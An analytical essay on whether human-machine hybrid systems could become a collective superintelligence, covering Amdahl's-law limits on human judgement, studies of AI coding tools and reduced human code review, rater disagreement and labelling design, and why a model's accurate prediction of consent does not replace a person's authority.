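Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually do whatever the others can, because it could develop them, although the forms differ in what they can do directly. For example, a slow collective might design a fast machine. This matters for hybrids because a system of people and software could build something that passes his threshold even if the system itself falls short.

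A hybrid system that calls on people for judgement is mainly a candidate for collective superintelligence. It can't have superhuman speed at any step where it waits for a person. Quality superintelligence is harder to rule out, since it would require the combination to have thoughts that neither the people nor the machines could have without the other.

### What the proponents claim

Pietro Michelucci, who directs the Human Computation Institute, and Janis Dickinson, a citizen-science researcher at Cornell, published one of the most ambitious proposals for human computation in *Science* in 2016. *The power of crowds* describes systems that combine people and computers to do what neither can do alone. Its examples include reCAPTCHA, which had by then digitised 13 million newspaper articles, and Wikipedia, which Quinn and Bederson had excluded from human computation because its contributors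 choose their own tasks.

They called microtasking, the use of small tasks, "inadequate" on its own for "wicked" problems such as climate change, disease and geopolitical conflict, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can humans and machines work together to tackle 'wicked' challenges?* In such problems, several systems interact and a remedy can have unexpected effects. They proposed a shared simulation of the world instead, which Michelucci described as a "dynamic Wikipedia" in a magazine interview, Turk's *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI*. An engineer might add a working model of an engine, and a chemist could then try new fuels in it. Sensors would keep the simulation up to date, and algorithms would return ideas to the participants for criticism and revision.

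Michelucci called this approach a way of cheating at artificial intelligence, because it borrows from people the abilities that software lacks. He also considered it safer, because people would keep control of the overall goals. He and Dickinson acknowledged that someone could use such a system to spread panic or manipulate behaviour. Their claim is about what a well-designed system might do one day, and they had no working example on the scale they described.

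In *Superminds*, Thomas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, credits hierarchies, markets, democracies and communities with almost all human achievements. He expects computers to make such groups smarter, partly through AI but perhaps more by connecting people to each other in new ways and in very large numbers, which he calls hyperconnectivity.

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis goes further, arguing in *Emergences* (2019) that corporations and nation states are already hybrid intelligences, made of people and technology, and that they are superhuman in some respects and weak in others. A corporation can follow the details of every bill in a legislature, which no individual can do. In the past, he says, companies could not grow very large without falling apart, and they filled skyscrapers with people whose whole job was to telephone colleagues. Information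 technology took over much of that work, but it also took decisions away from employees. A clerk could once ignore an unkind or senseless policy, but if the policy is in the software, she may be unable to help a customer even if she wants to.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was at the same discussion, objected that the East India Company had been huge long before computers. He then answered his own objection by saying that the company had developed a kind of information technology. It had schools teach people to write and calculate in a uniform way, so that it could substitute one clerk for another anywhere in its operations. On that account, large organisations relied on interchangeable workers well before any program called them.

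Hillis also believes that these hybrids pursue goals of their own, which may differ from those of their owners, staff and customers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that people had on average become healthier and safer since corporations and modern states appeared, so she saw no general reason why the goals should conflict. They disagree about whether such systems are good for people, which does not settle how capable the systems are.

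E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, made the broadest claim in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of religions, democracies, cultures and corporations, which have capabilities that people lack on their own. This is true of many organisations and many tasks by the first standard but false by Bostrom's, which Weyl was not using. He wanted engineers to stop treating superintelligence as a machine separate from people, because he thinks that a machine without human feedback is dangerous and less useful.

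One of Weyl's examples conflicts with treating workers as interchangeable parts. Under the Kaizen system in post-war Japan, factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process and their place in it, which helped them improve their own steps. A worker who sees only one photograph and two buttons has no such information. If Weyl is right about why Kaizen worked, a hybrid built entirely from isolated microtasks would lack much of what made his other examples powerful.

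### Four premises

It doesn't follow from the success of existing organisations that adding people and software would eventually produce a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. That conclusion needs four further premises:

1. People and machines can divide hard problems into parts that they can handle.
2. The cost of coordination grows more slowly than output.
3. The system catches its errors before they spoil the result.
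4. The people do not become the bottleneck.

The evidence on the first premise is mixed, because the crowd-work experiments succeeded mostly when the parts of the task were nearly independent or when someone who understood the whole task had found a good way to divide it.

As a group grows, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 1,000 people form 499,500, so a large group in which everyone consulted everyone else would have no time for other work. Organisations avoid this by having most members talk to only a few others, but information then passes through several people before it reaches someone who can use it, and some of it gets lost.

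To illustrate how a larger population might help, Bostrom imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and he expects new ideas to appear there very quickly. A member of the reading group disputed this in the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*. He had calculated from four lists of significant advances that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organised. Scientists can read only so many papers, and a few well-known authors get most of the attention, so the amount of good work that gets recognised does not grow in proportion to the size of the field.

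A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, was fairly simple and won a Nobel prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment in the same field could mean stacking several such layers, attaching wires in exact positions and dissolving the base underneath. He also asked whether anyone believed science would progress as fast as it does now if it were as small as it was in the 1700s.

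His question is a good one, because the per-scientist figures seem to imply that it would. The figures may partly reflect how the lists are made. A list of each period's great advances tends to have a similar number of entries however much scientists discovered, so output per scientist, measured this way, has to fall as the profession grows. But both explanations could be true, and either would make MegaEarth's output much less than a million times Earth's.

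A language model can read every paper in a field, including those that nobody cites, and bring relevant results to the people who need them. This could relieve the shortage of attention, at least if the model can distinguish good results from bad ones.

The third premise is the hardest to assess in general. Voting among workers removes independent errors but not shared ones, and a larger system has more steps that can go wrong. The best prospects are in fields where a machine can check an answer with little computation, such as parts of mathematics and programming.

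### Insights that a group might never reach

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that groups cannot reach some insights however many members they have. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that 10,000 average physicists working together to invent general relativity would probably have failed, because Einstein was thinking on a qualitatively higher level. It adds that groups are also limited in speed, since no number of people can write an operating system in one minute.

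Nobody can run the experiment with the physicists, but a calculation helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that each of 10,000 physicists independently has one chance in 10,000 of finding the theory. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If each has one chance in a billion, the probability is about one in 100,000. If the idea is beyond an average physicist, the probability is zero for a group of any size. Adding members therefore helps only if each has some chance of reaching the insight alone. Alexander's argument requires that some insights be beyond every member of the group.

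To succeed, the group must also recognise the right idea among 10,000 proposals. A majority vote might well reject a strange theory that only its inventor understood. Arbital notes that companies can pool forecasts through internal prediction markets, although few do. It argues that nobody has found a comparable way to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better than the best individual's, and that companies often act less intelligently than their smartest employee.

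One correct reply is that a real group need not be average, since a university can hire Einstein. But on that problem the university is then only as good as Einstein with assistants, just as the company playing Go was only as good as its best player.

A better reply is that insights seldom come from one person working alone. General relativity uses a geometry that Bernhard Riemann developed in the nineteenth century, and Einstein learned it with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. A group can also work towards an insight over decades, with each generation starting from what the last one wrote down. An apparent leap may consist of steps that less exceptional people could have taken. If so, the physicists in the example would need more time, better teaching and a way to keep their partial results, and whether they would then succeed is an open question.

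The most important reply for hybrids is that Alexander's argument concerns groups of people. Adding an AI model to a group is different from adding another average physicist, and a hybrid that includes a model might reach an insight that its human members could not, although that insight may then come from the model alone.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander responded to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had compared fears of superintelligent AI to runaway capitalism. Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers", which pursue a goal such as profit while ignoring much of what people value. Evolution is another such optimiser, and it has no intelligence in the ordinary sense. A system can therefore be powerful and indifferent to human values without being able to come up with general relativity.

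The slowness of large organisations is a weaker objection than it may seem, because Bostrom defines the collective form by how well a system performs and does not require it to be quick. According to the reading-group notes, an organisation does its thinking beforehand. If somebody steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, for example, an employee may stop him, but no faster than anyone else would. The company may have spent months working out how to place, train and pay staff so that somebody would be there to react, and it may have done so better than any individual could.

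### How much time people take

The time people spend answering the machine's calls limits how much a hybrid gains from faster machines. Suppose that a project takes 100 hours, of which the machine works for 90 and people spend 10 answering its calls. If the machine becomes 50 times faster, its part takes 1.8 hours. The people still take 10, so the project takes 11.8 hours and is about 8.5 times faster.

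| Machine part runs | Machine hours | Human hours | Whole project is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original speed | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 45 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 50 times faster | 1.8 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9 |

The project can never become more than 10 times faster, because the human calls take a tenth of the original time. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If people take a share *h* of the original time and the machine becomes *k* times faster, the project becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times faster, which cannot exceed 1/*h*.

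Once the machine is 50 times faster, further speedups would save less than two hours. Cutting the human time from 10 hours to 5 would shorten the project to 6.8 hours, making it 14.7 times faster than the original. Developers who care about speed will therefore look for calls to humans that they can remove.

She can also divide the judgements among several people. The limit of 10 assumes that people answer one after another. If the ten hours consist of independent judgements, ten people can make them in one hour, and the project takes 2.8 hours, nearly 36 times faster. This doesn't work when each question depends on the previous answer, as it often does when a person is steering research.

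Dividing the work among more people shortens the wait, but each project still takes ten hours of human time. A thousand people working eight hours a day can answer enough requests for 800 projects a day, and faster machines will not raise that number. Projects will also queue if requests arrive at irregular times.

These limits don't rule out a collective superintelligence. If all scientific research were ten times faster, a century's work would take a decade, which most people would probably consider a large change. But a system with a fixed need for human judgement can gain only so much from better machines, a limit that doesn't apply to systems without that need.

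### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software companies have come closest to testing the fourth premise, because AI tools have made writing code much faster while people still do much of the checking and releasing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The researchers compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using such tools privately.

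A programmer saves related changes to the code as a commit. She then bundles commits into a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to the main version. A release is a packaged version of the software. Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, multiplied activity as follows:

| Stage | Multiplied by |
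|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with further effort, much of it human. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

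In their model, if human effort stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor *A*, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(*θ* × *A*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* says how strongly that stage depends on code (the exponents follow from the estimate of 0.25). Suppose that *θ* is 0.9, so that 1 per cent more code at first produces 0.9 per cent more output. Twice as much code then gives 1.68 times the output, and an unlimited supply gives only 2.15 times. The gain shrinks again at every later stage. In practice, developers can spend the time they save on reviewing, which this calculation leaves out.

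A human bottleneck would produce the pattern in the table, but it isn't the only possible cause. AI tools may write longer code for the same feature, and developers may start projects they never intend to release. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased. Human review can't fully explain this, because these apps had already been released. Either many of them were poor, or users need more time to find them.

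*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the bottleneck at one mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI accounts for only part of the increase, according to He and colleagues, whose main estimate is that it made a given developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the firm also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

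The firm called on human reviewers less often, though by Amdahl's law they should have held it back. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also gave less feedback. The share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

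Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The missing human reviews may have contributed little, the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, or the damage may be of a kind that these measures miss, such as code that is hard to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how the software works, which a count of reversed changes does not measure. The rollout was not randomised, so other changes at the firm may have affected the results.

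The firm's experience suggests a dilemma in trying to turn a hybrid into a superintelligence by using faster machines. The system's calls to people limit how fast it can get, and dropping them removes that limit but makes the system depend less and less on people.

### Whose ability is it?

An ablation can show how much a hybrid system's ability depends on the people in it. If a tester replaces every human call with a call to another model and the results stay the same, the ability comes from the machines. If such a system were a superintelligence, the people in it would not be what made it one.

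The idea of a hybrid superintelligence adds something new only if the system passes Bostrom's threshold and could not do so without its people. That may be possible only for a short period. While the machines are weak, even a well-organised hybrid falls short. Once the machines are strong enough, people who overrule them may do more harm than good, like the reviewer in the earlier calculation who stopped being useful when the machine's accuracy reached about 92 per cent. There may be no such period if machines pass the threshold alone before any hybrid does.

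Machines would take longer to replace some human contributions. A model cannot supply a patient's consent or a preference that she has never expressed. Without these, a system might do the wrong thing, however intelligent it was. But consent makes an action permissible without making the system better at solving problems, so it is odd to count it towards superintelligence. It is less odd to count knowledge of what people want, because a system that plans a city badly for lack of it has failed at its task.

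Mathematics is a useful case because machines can do much of the checking. If a model writes a proof in Lean, a language that lets software verify each step, the third premise can hold without calls to a human. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should and decide whether the result is interesting. A proof in ordinary prose lacks this guarantee, so a person may have to read it closely. If each such proof took a mathematician 20 hours to check, 100 would take about a year of full-time work.

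The number of proofs that such a system produces does not show how much people contributed to them. Measuring their contribution requires knowing who chose the problems, how often somebody redirected the model, and whether another model could have redirected it equally well. Even if people contributed almost nothing, success in mathematics alone would not meet Bostrom's standard, which requires vast superiority in many fields.

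The same difficulty arises when AI agents do research on AI. A company could count how many of its agents' tasks needed human intervention, but it would be measuring itself and would have a commercial interest in how capable its models appear.

Such a count also omits how long the people took, which is needed to apply Amdahl's law. Faster machines could speed up a six-hour task by a factor of up to 72 if the human part takes five minutes, but only by a factor of up to three if it takes two hours. The count would treat both as a task that needed intervention.

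The count also would not show what the interventions contributed. A researcher may have made the difference between success and failure by stopping an agent from pursuing a hopeless idea, or may only have restarted a crashed program, which software could do.

An ablation could help to tell these cases apart, but it would miss the human contribution of choosing the goal. A researcher who gives an agent its goal starts the exchange herself, so this is not a human call. A tester could replace every human call with a model, find no change in the results, and still have a system that works only on problems that people chose.

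## What is left out when a judgement is returned as an answer

Replacing a person with a model and comparing the results can show only what the person contributed through her answers, and a judgement often involves more than the answer. When a worker presses "yes", the program receives the word but not her doubts, her reasons or her opinion of the question. How much this matters depends on what the program needed from her.

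### Five requests that a "yes" can answer

Suppose that someone posts a photograph of a house on a social media site with the caption "Everyone should pay Councillor Reed a visit tonight". Some users report the post as a threat, and its author replies that he was inviting people to a peaceful protest. The site's moderation program could send people at least five different yes-or-no questions:

| Request | Question | What "yes" means | What would make it a mistake |
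|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Does the photograph show a house number? | I can see one. | There is no number. |
| Classification | Is the post a threat under the site's rules? | It belongs in that category. | The rule, properly read, does not cover it. |
| Estimate | Will anyone go to the house because of the post? | I think it more likely than not. | The evidence pointed the other way. |
| Evaluation | Would it be right to remove the post? | The reasons for removal are stronger. | The reasons against are stronger, though people may never agree on this. |
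| Authorisation | Do you approve its removal? | The program may now remove it. | It cannot be false, but it may be unwise, or she may have no right to give it. |

Anyone can check a report against the photograph. An estimate is harder to check, because one quiet evening doesn't prove that the danger was small, so the requester needs a record of many similar posts. The site has no answer key for an evaluation. An authorisation is an act, because the program has no permission to remove a post until the moderator approves the removal.

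Designers go wrong when they ask for one kind of judgement and use it as another. Eight workers in ten might expect people to go to the house without thinking that the site should delete the call to protest. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people's labels implied more violations when they were asked about a fact than when they were asked whether the same item broke a rule based on that fact. According to SciTechDaily, the average gap ranged from 8 per cent for pictures judged against a dress code to 20 per cent for pictures of dogs.

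A landlord who bans aggressive dogs might use a program that asks workers whether a dog looks aggressive and treats every "yes" as a breach. The program will probably report more breaches than if it had asked the same workers whether the dog violated the ban. Balagopalan suggested that people are more lenient when they apply a rule, although the study did not test why. Developers often make this substitution when they reuse labels from factual questions to train models that decide whether someone has broken a rule.

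### When the question is the wrong one

There are three main arguments that judgement does not fit a fixed answer format. The first is that judging includes deciding whether the question is the right one. Whoever writes a form to check whether Reed's post is a threat has assumed that threats are the issue. A worker might think the post is harmless in intent but that the house number lets any stranger find Reed's home. She would say so in a meeting, but on the form she can only press "yes" or "no".

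*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes an experiment in which workers read sentences from medical texts and chose which of 16 relations, such as "treats" or "causes", each sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. They could also choose "none" or "other". Across 30 sentences, their most popular choice was "other", so the list of relations did not suit the sentences. Without that option, the researchers would have received a full set of answers and no sign of the problem.

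The best reply is that designers can let workers reject or rewrite the question. An "other" button is easy to add, and an AI agent can read a worker's explanation and ask a better question. But if a rejection earns as much as an answer, workers can make money fastest by rejecting everything, and if it earns nothing, few will bother. The requester could pay for a rejection only when it comes with a better question, and have a second worker confirm that it is better.

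If people can reject all the available labels, somebody also has to use those rejections. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), people labelling pairs of sentences could answer "I don't know" if no label seemed suitable, and they did so 331 times. The researchers published these answers but left them out of the next stage of the study. An orchestrator with no step for handling "I don't know" would also have to leave such answers out.

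### Applying a rule

The second argument is that applying a rule takes judgement that no further rule can supply. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant called understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the ability to tell whether a case falls under a given rule. General instructions for applying rules would themselves be rules, and people would need judgement to apply those too. Adding more rules only repeats the problem, so at some point a person has to see that a case fits a rule without further instructions.

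The site's rules might forbid statements that would make a reasonable person fear violence. If moderators disagree about Reed's post, the site can add a rule that an invitation to someone's home counts as a threat when the mood is hostile, but the moderators then have to judge whether the mood is hostile.

Kant concluded that judgement "can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still misapply them to a patient, because he lacks the talent or has had too little practice with examples.

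More detailed rules can make answers worse. Aroyo and Welty mention labelling guidelines that took more than a year to write and assumed that geographical relations never change. One sentence to be labelled said that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital. The guidelines required people to label her as located in the capital, although the sentence can clearly mean that she had left. They found that making guidelines more precise removed disagreement without improving quality, because people had to choose answers they might not believe.

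Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, made judgement the dividing line between people and computers. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*, he accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

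In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used "reckoning" for the calculating intelligence at which computers excel. He reserved "judgement" for deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but said that nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to judgement.

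The blog review *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (drossbucket, 2022) describes an example from Smith's 2019 book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in its slot. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file onto the wrong stick. Smith says the computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. Someone with judgement, in Smith's sense, knows that her description of a thing can be wrong and that the thing itself takes precedence.

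The reviewer found it hard to tell how much of this is a specific theory and how much is a broad vision. Smith's "judgement" ranges from the ability to treat an object as an object to wisdom and even virtue, and a machine might have some of these but not others.

A requester can reply that she needs the right answer, not an account of where it came from. Kant's discussion partly supports her. He says examples sharpen judgement, and engineers train classifiers on examples. He uses the concept of a dog as an illustration, and describes the mind's way of picturing one as an art concealed "in the depths of the human soul". Software now recognises dogs, although nobody has written that art down as rules. The regress shows that no set of rules can be complete, but a machine may still learn what the rules leave out.

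This reply holds as long as the answers remain right in cases unlike the earlier ones, and a tester can check this with the method Smith's trickster used. She could show the moderation program Reed's post again, replacing only the building in the photograph with the town hall where he meets residents every week, and see whether the program's answer changes as a sensible person's would. Weizenbaum's objection is about what people ought to let machines decide, so it would apply even if the program answered every case correctly.

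### Knowing the situation and the stakes

The third argument is that a judgement depends on what the judge knows about the situation. A worker in another country sees only a caption about visiting a councillor. Someone from the town may know that a crowd broke another councillor's windows last week, or that Reed has invited everyone to a street party.

The right answer also depends on what the program will do with it. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the post is a real threat, and that missing a real threat would do 9 units of harm. If "yes" only hides the post until a moderator reviews it, a mistaken "yes" might do 1 unit of harm. She should then say "yes" whenever the chance of a threat is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If "yes" closes the author's account permanently and alerts the police, a mistaken "yes" might do 36 units of harm, and the threshold rises to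 36/(36 + 9), or 80 per cent. With the same belief about the post, she should say "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, so she has to guess if nobody has told her what the program does with a "yes".

A designer can avoid part of this problem by asking her for the 40 per cent and having the program apply the threshold. But then the designer has to decide how bad a missed threat is compared with a silenced protest, and that evaluation may have been the reason for asking a person.

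Designers can also supply more context, but workers need time to read it. At $15 an hour, a judgement of the caption that takes 15 seconds costs about 6 cents. If the worker first spends 5 minutes and 45 seconds reading the discussion under the post, the site's rules and a local news report, her answer costs $1.50, 24 times as much. Five independent answers would cost $7.50, and this added expense removes most of the advantage of asking a small, self-contained question.

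The cost per answer falls if the same person stays with the subject. If she reads the background once and then judges 20 posts from the same dispute, the reading adds about 17 seconds to each post, and each answer costs about 13 cents. But the requester then has to keep sending her the questions instead of using whoever is free. A model could write a shorter briefing for people who don't know the dispute, but it would have to judge which facts they need.

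### Six raters against four

A fixed format loses more information when a program combines several people's answers into one. Suppose ten raters (workers who label or score things) judge whether Reed's post is a threat, and six say "yes" and four say "no". A majority vote returns "yes", just as it would if all ten had agreed. Yet if 60 per cent of all possible raters would say "yes", a new group of ten would produce a majority for "no" about one time in six, and a tie about one time in five.

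The result also conceals what the raters thought. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with a form on which she marks every answer she considers reasonable. Two invented groups show what forced choice can hide:

| | Divided group | Undecided group |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
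| Only "no" is reasonable | 4 | 2 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 6, of whom 4 pick "yes" if they must choose |
| **Forced-choice vote** | **6 to 4** | **6 to 4** |
| Would accept "yes" | 6 | 8 |
| Would accept "no" | 4 | 8 |

Whatever the site decides, at least four people in the divided group will think it decided wrongly, but only two in the undecided group will. The two groups cast identical votes, so the site can distinguish them only by changing the form.

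Reducing judgements to a single correct label affects the choice of AI systems to stand in for human raters. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments. Choosing among the models in the standard way, by comparing their answers with a single correct label for each item, led to a model that performed 34 per cent worse than the one the researchers chose after allowing for items with more than one reasonable answer.

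Aroyo and Welty call the single correct label a fallacy for questions of meaning. Their workers all agreed that a sentence describing antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus states that antibiotics treat typhus. They disagreed about a sentence on the use of DDT, when antibiotics were scarce, against the insects that carry typhus. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat typhus, and the spread of answers reflected this vagueness. Asking experts would not have settled such questions, since the medical experts agreed on only 30 per cent of sentences.

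Their method therefore records how many workers chose each relation. The proportions stabilized at about 15 to 20 workers per sentence, far more than most requesters pay for.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their evidence shows only that some sentences have several reasonable readings. If consensus made an answer true, the workers who labelled every wolf as a dog in the earlier example would have been right. Their scoring system could penalise the one worker who recognised the wolves, because it rates people as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and seldom agree with anyone else.

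Other researchers keep the spread of answers in different ways. A soft label would record Reed's post as 60 per cent "threat". *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) applies soft labels to emotions and notes that only a few past datasets included every rater's answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree with each other and gives each group its own label, so a program could report that one group sees a threat and another does not.

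Keeping the spread of raters' answers has not yet made models much better at predicting it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested models on Arabic comments that raters had checked for sexism. Training on soft or individual labels changed where the models matched the raters more than how closely they matched them overall. At distinguishing disputed comments from unanimous ones, the models trained on soft labels beat a simple word-frequency method by only 0.01 to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For now, the better reason to keep individual answers is that they help people find the cases that need discussion.

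### When variation is noise

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025, criticise treating human disagreement as technical noise. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make nearly the opposite complaint in their book *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same, and argue that organisations have much more of it than they realise. If one moderator would remove Reed's post and another would leave it up, the outcome depends on who is working that evening. Reed could reasonably call that unfair, even if he had no view on which moderator was right.

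Noise also makes estimates less accurate. Suppose three people predict how many protesters will come, and say 40, 50 and 60. Then 45 come. The average prediction is 50, so the group's bias is 5. The individual errors are −5, 5 and 15, and the average of their squares is 91.7. This is the square of the bias (25) plus the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean (66.7). If all three had said 50, the average squared error would have been nearly three-quarters lower, even though the group would have known no more about protests.

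That calculation needs a true number to compare with the predictions. If raters disagree about whether a site should allow protests at politicians' homes, averaging their opinions does not bring the site closer to any such number. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein exclude matters of taste, on which nobody expects agreement. Moderation is harder to classify, because people disagree about values but the site still has to treat similar posts alike. The site could keep the disagreement visible while it chooses a policy, and then try to reduce variation in how moderators apply it. Kant's regress limits the second step, because moderators will still meet cases the policy does not clearly cover.

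### Telling an error from a difference in values

To decide whether variation is unwanted, a requester has to know where it comes from. Weber-Genzel and colleagues developed a test that separates mistakes from legitimate differences. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they said whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and gave a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, they saw everyone's answers and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted an answer as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

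By this standard, 37.6 per cent of the pairs had at least one error. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different answers per pair only from 1.76 to 1.50, so disagreement remained. The error rate may not be typical, since the researchers deliberately chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

In one pair of sentences, the first said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said the price could be as much as $5. One person called this a contradiction and later rejected her own reason, presumably because a lowest price does not rule out a high one. Two of the other three people accepted her reason, so a vote among them would have kept the mistake.

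A requester could extend the test to disagreements about values. For Reed's post, it might go like this:

1. Each rater gives an answer and a reason. Some time later, she sees all the reasons without names. If she withdraws her answer, it was probably a slip.
2. The requester supplies facts that some raters lacked, such as the broken windows. If a rater changes her answer, she had been missing information.
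3. The requester clarifies the wording, for example by saying whether "threat" includes encouraging other people to gather. If a rater changes her answer now, the question was ambiguous.
4. If a rater accepts the facts and the wording but keeps her answer, the remaining disagreement is probably about values.

Suppose one of the four people who said "no" had overlooked the house number, and two had not heard about the windows. When they learn this, all three change their answers. The fourth knows everything the others know, but thinks a site should allow any political speech short of an explicit threat. The vote is now nine to one, and of the four original "no" answers, only hers raises a question about the site's policy.

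*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) similarly distinguishes disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement that follows raters' social position, such as their political party, race or gender. For the second kind, it recommends modelling the full range of answers. However, not every difference between groups is about values. People from the town might answer differently from outsiders because they have heard about the windows.

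The test catches only mistakes that people recognise when they look again. The workers who took wolves for dogs would probably give the same answer a month later, so a factual question still needs an outside check. The test is also slow, and each of the four people in the sentence study spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. *EVADE* (2025) examines whether language models can generate and check explanations themselves. This might save time, but a model's explanation of a rater's answer may not match her actual reason.

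### Accuracy and authority

A report, a classification or an estimate gives the requesting program information. A model can replace the person who provides that information if it is more accurate and detects bad questions as often as the person would. But a model cannot replace a person's authorisation just by being more accurate, which is why the Human Tool framework listed a person's authority separately from her abilities and knowledge.

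Suppose a newspaper wants to print Reed's home address, and a model predicts with 99 per cent accuracy whether people will agree to such requests. If the model predicts that Reed will agree, the newspaper still doesn't have his permission. Across 10,000 people, the model would be wrong about roughly 100, but even those it was right about would not have consented, because nobody would have asked them.

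The difference becomes clear when the person and the model disagree. If a worker and a model read different house numbers in a photograph, someone can check the photograph to find out which is right. But if the model predicts that Reed will agree and he refuses, the model was wrong, and the newspaper would not be entitled to ignore his refusal however accurate the model became.

Voting works the same way. A forecaster might expect a candidate to win by 520 votes to 480, but if 505 of the 1,000 voters choose her opponent, the opponent wins. A town that replaced its election with the forecast would wrong its voters even when the forecast was correct, because they would have no chance to decide.

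A professional's sign-off provides both information and authority. When an engineer approves a bridge, the town gets her opinion that it is safe, and a model may eventually give a more reliable opinion. The town also gets someone who must answer for the decision, although she may not deserve the blame if she had no real chance to check. Evaluations can also provide more than information. A model might accurately predict what residents consider fair, but the council still has to ask them if it has promised them a say.

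Predicted consent sometimes counts. If a patient is unconscious, doctors may have to act on their best estimate of what she would want. Law and medical custom accept the estimate because she cannot speak for herself. Once she can, her own answer replaces it, however good the estimate was.

People can delegate authority to machines in advance. A customer who tells her bank to pay every electricity bill under $200 has authorised next month's payment, even though the software won't ask her about it. Reed could let an AI agent accept interview requests for him in the same way. So a decision can have a person's authority without the software consulting anyone when the decision is made. But the customer's authority came from her instruction. Her bank could not start moving her money just because its software had become very good at predicting her wishes. That accuracy would give her a reason to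 delegate, but she could still decline.

She can also delegate only the authority she has. A moderator may be able to let a program remove posts, but she cannot let it consent on Reed's behalf. Institutions restrict some kinds of delegation too. A shareholder can usually appoint someone to cast her vote at a company meeting, but a citizen normally can't have a program cast hers in a general election.

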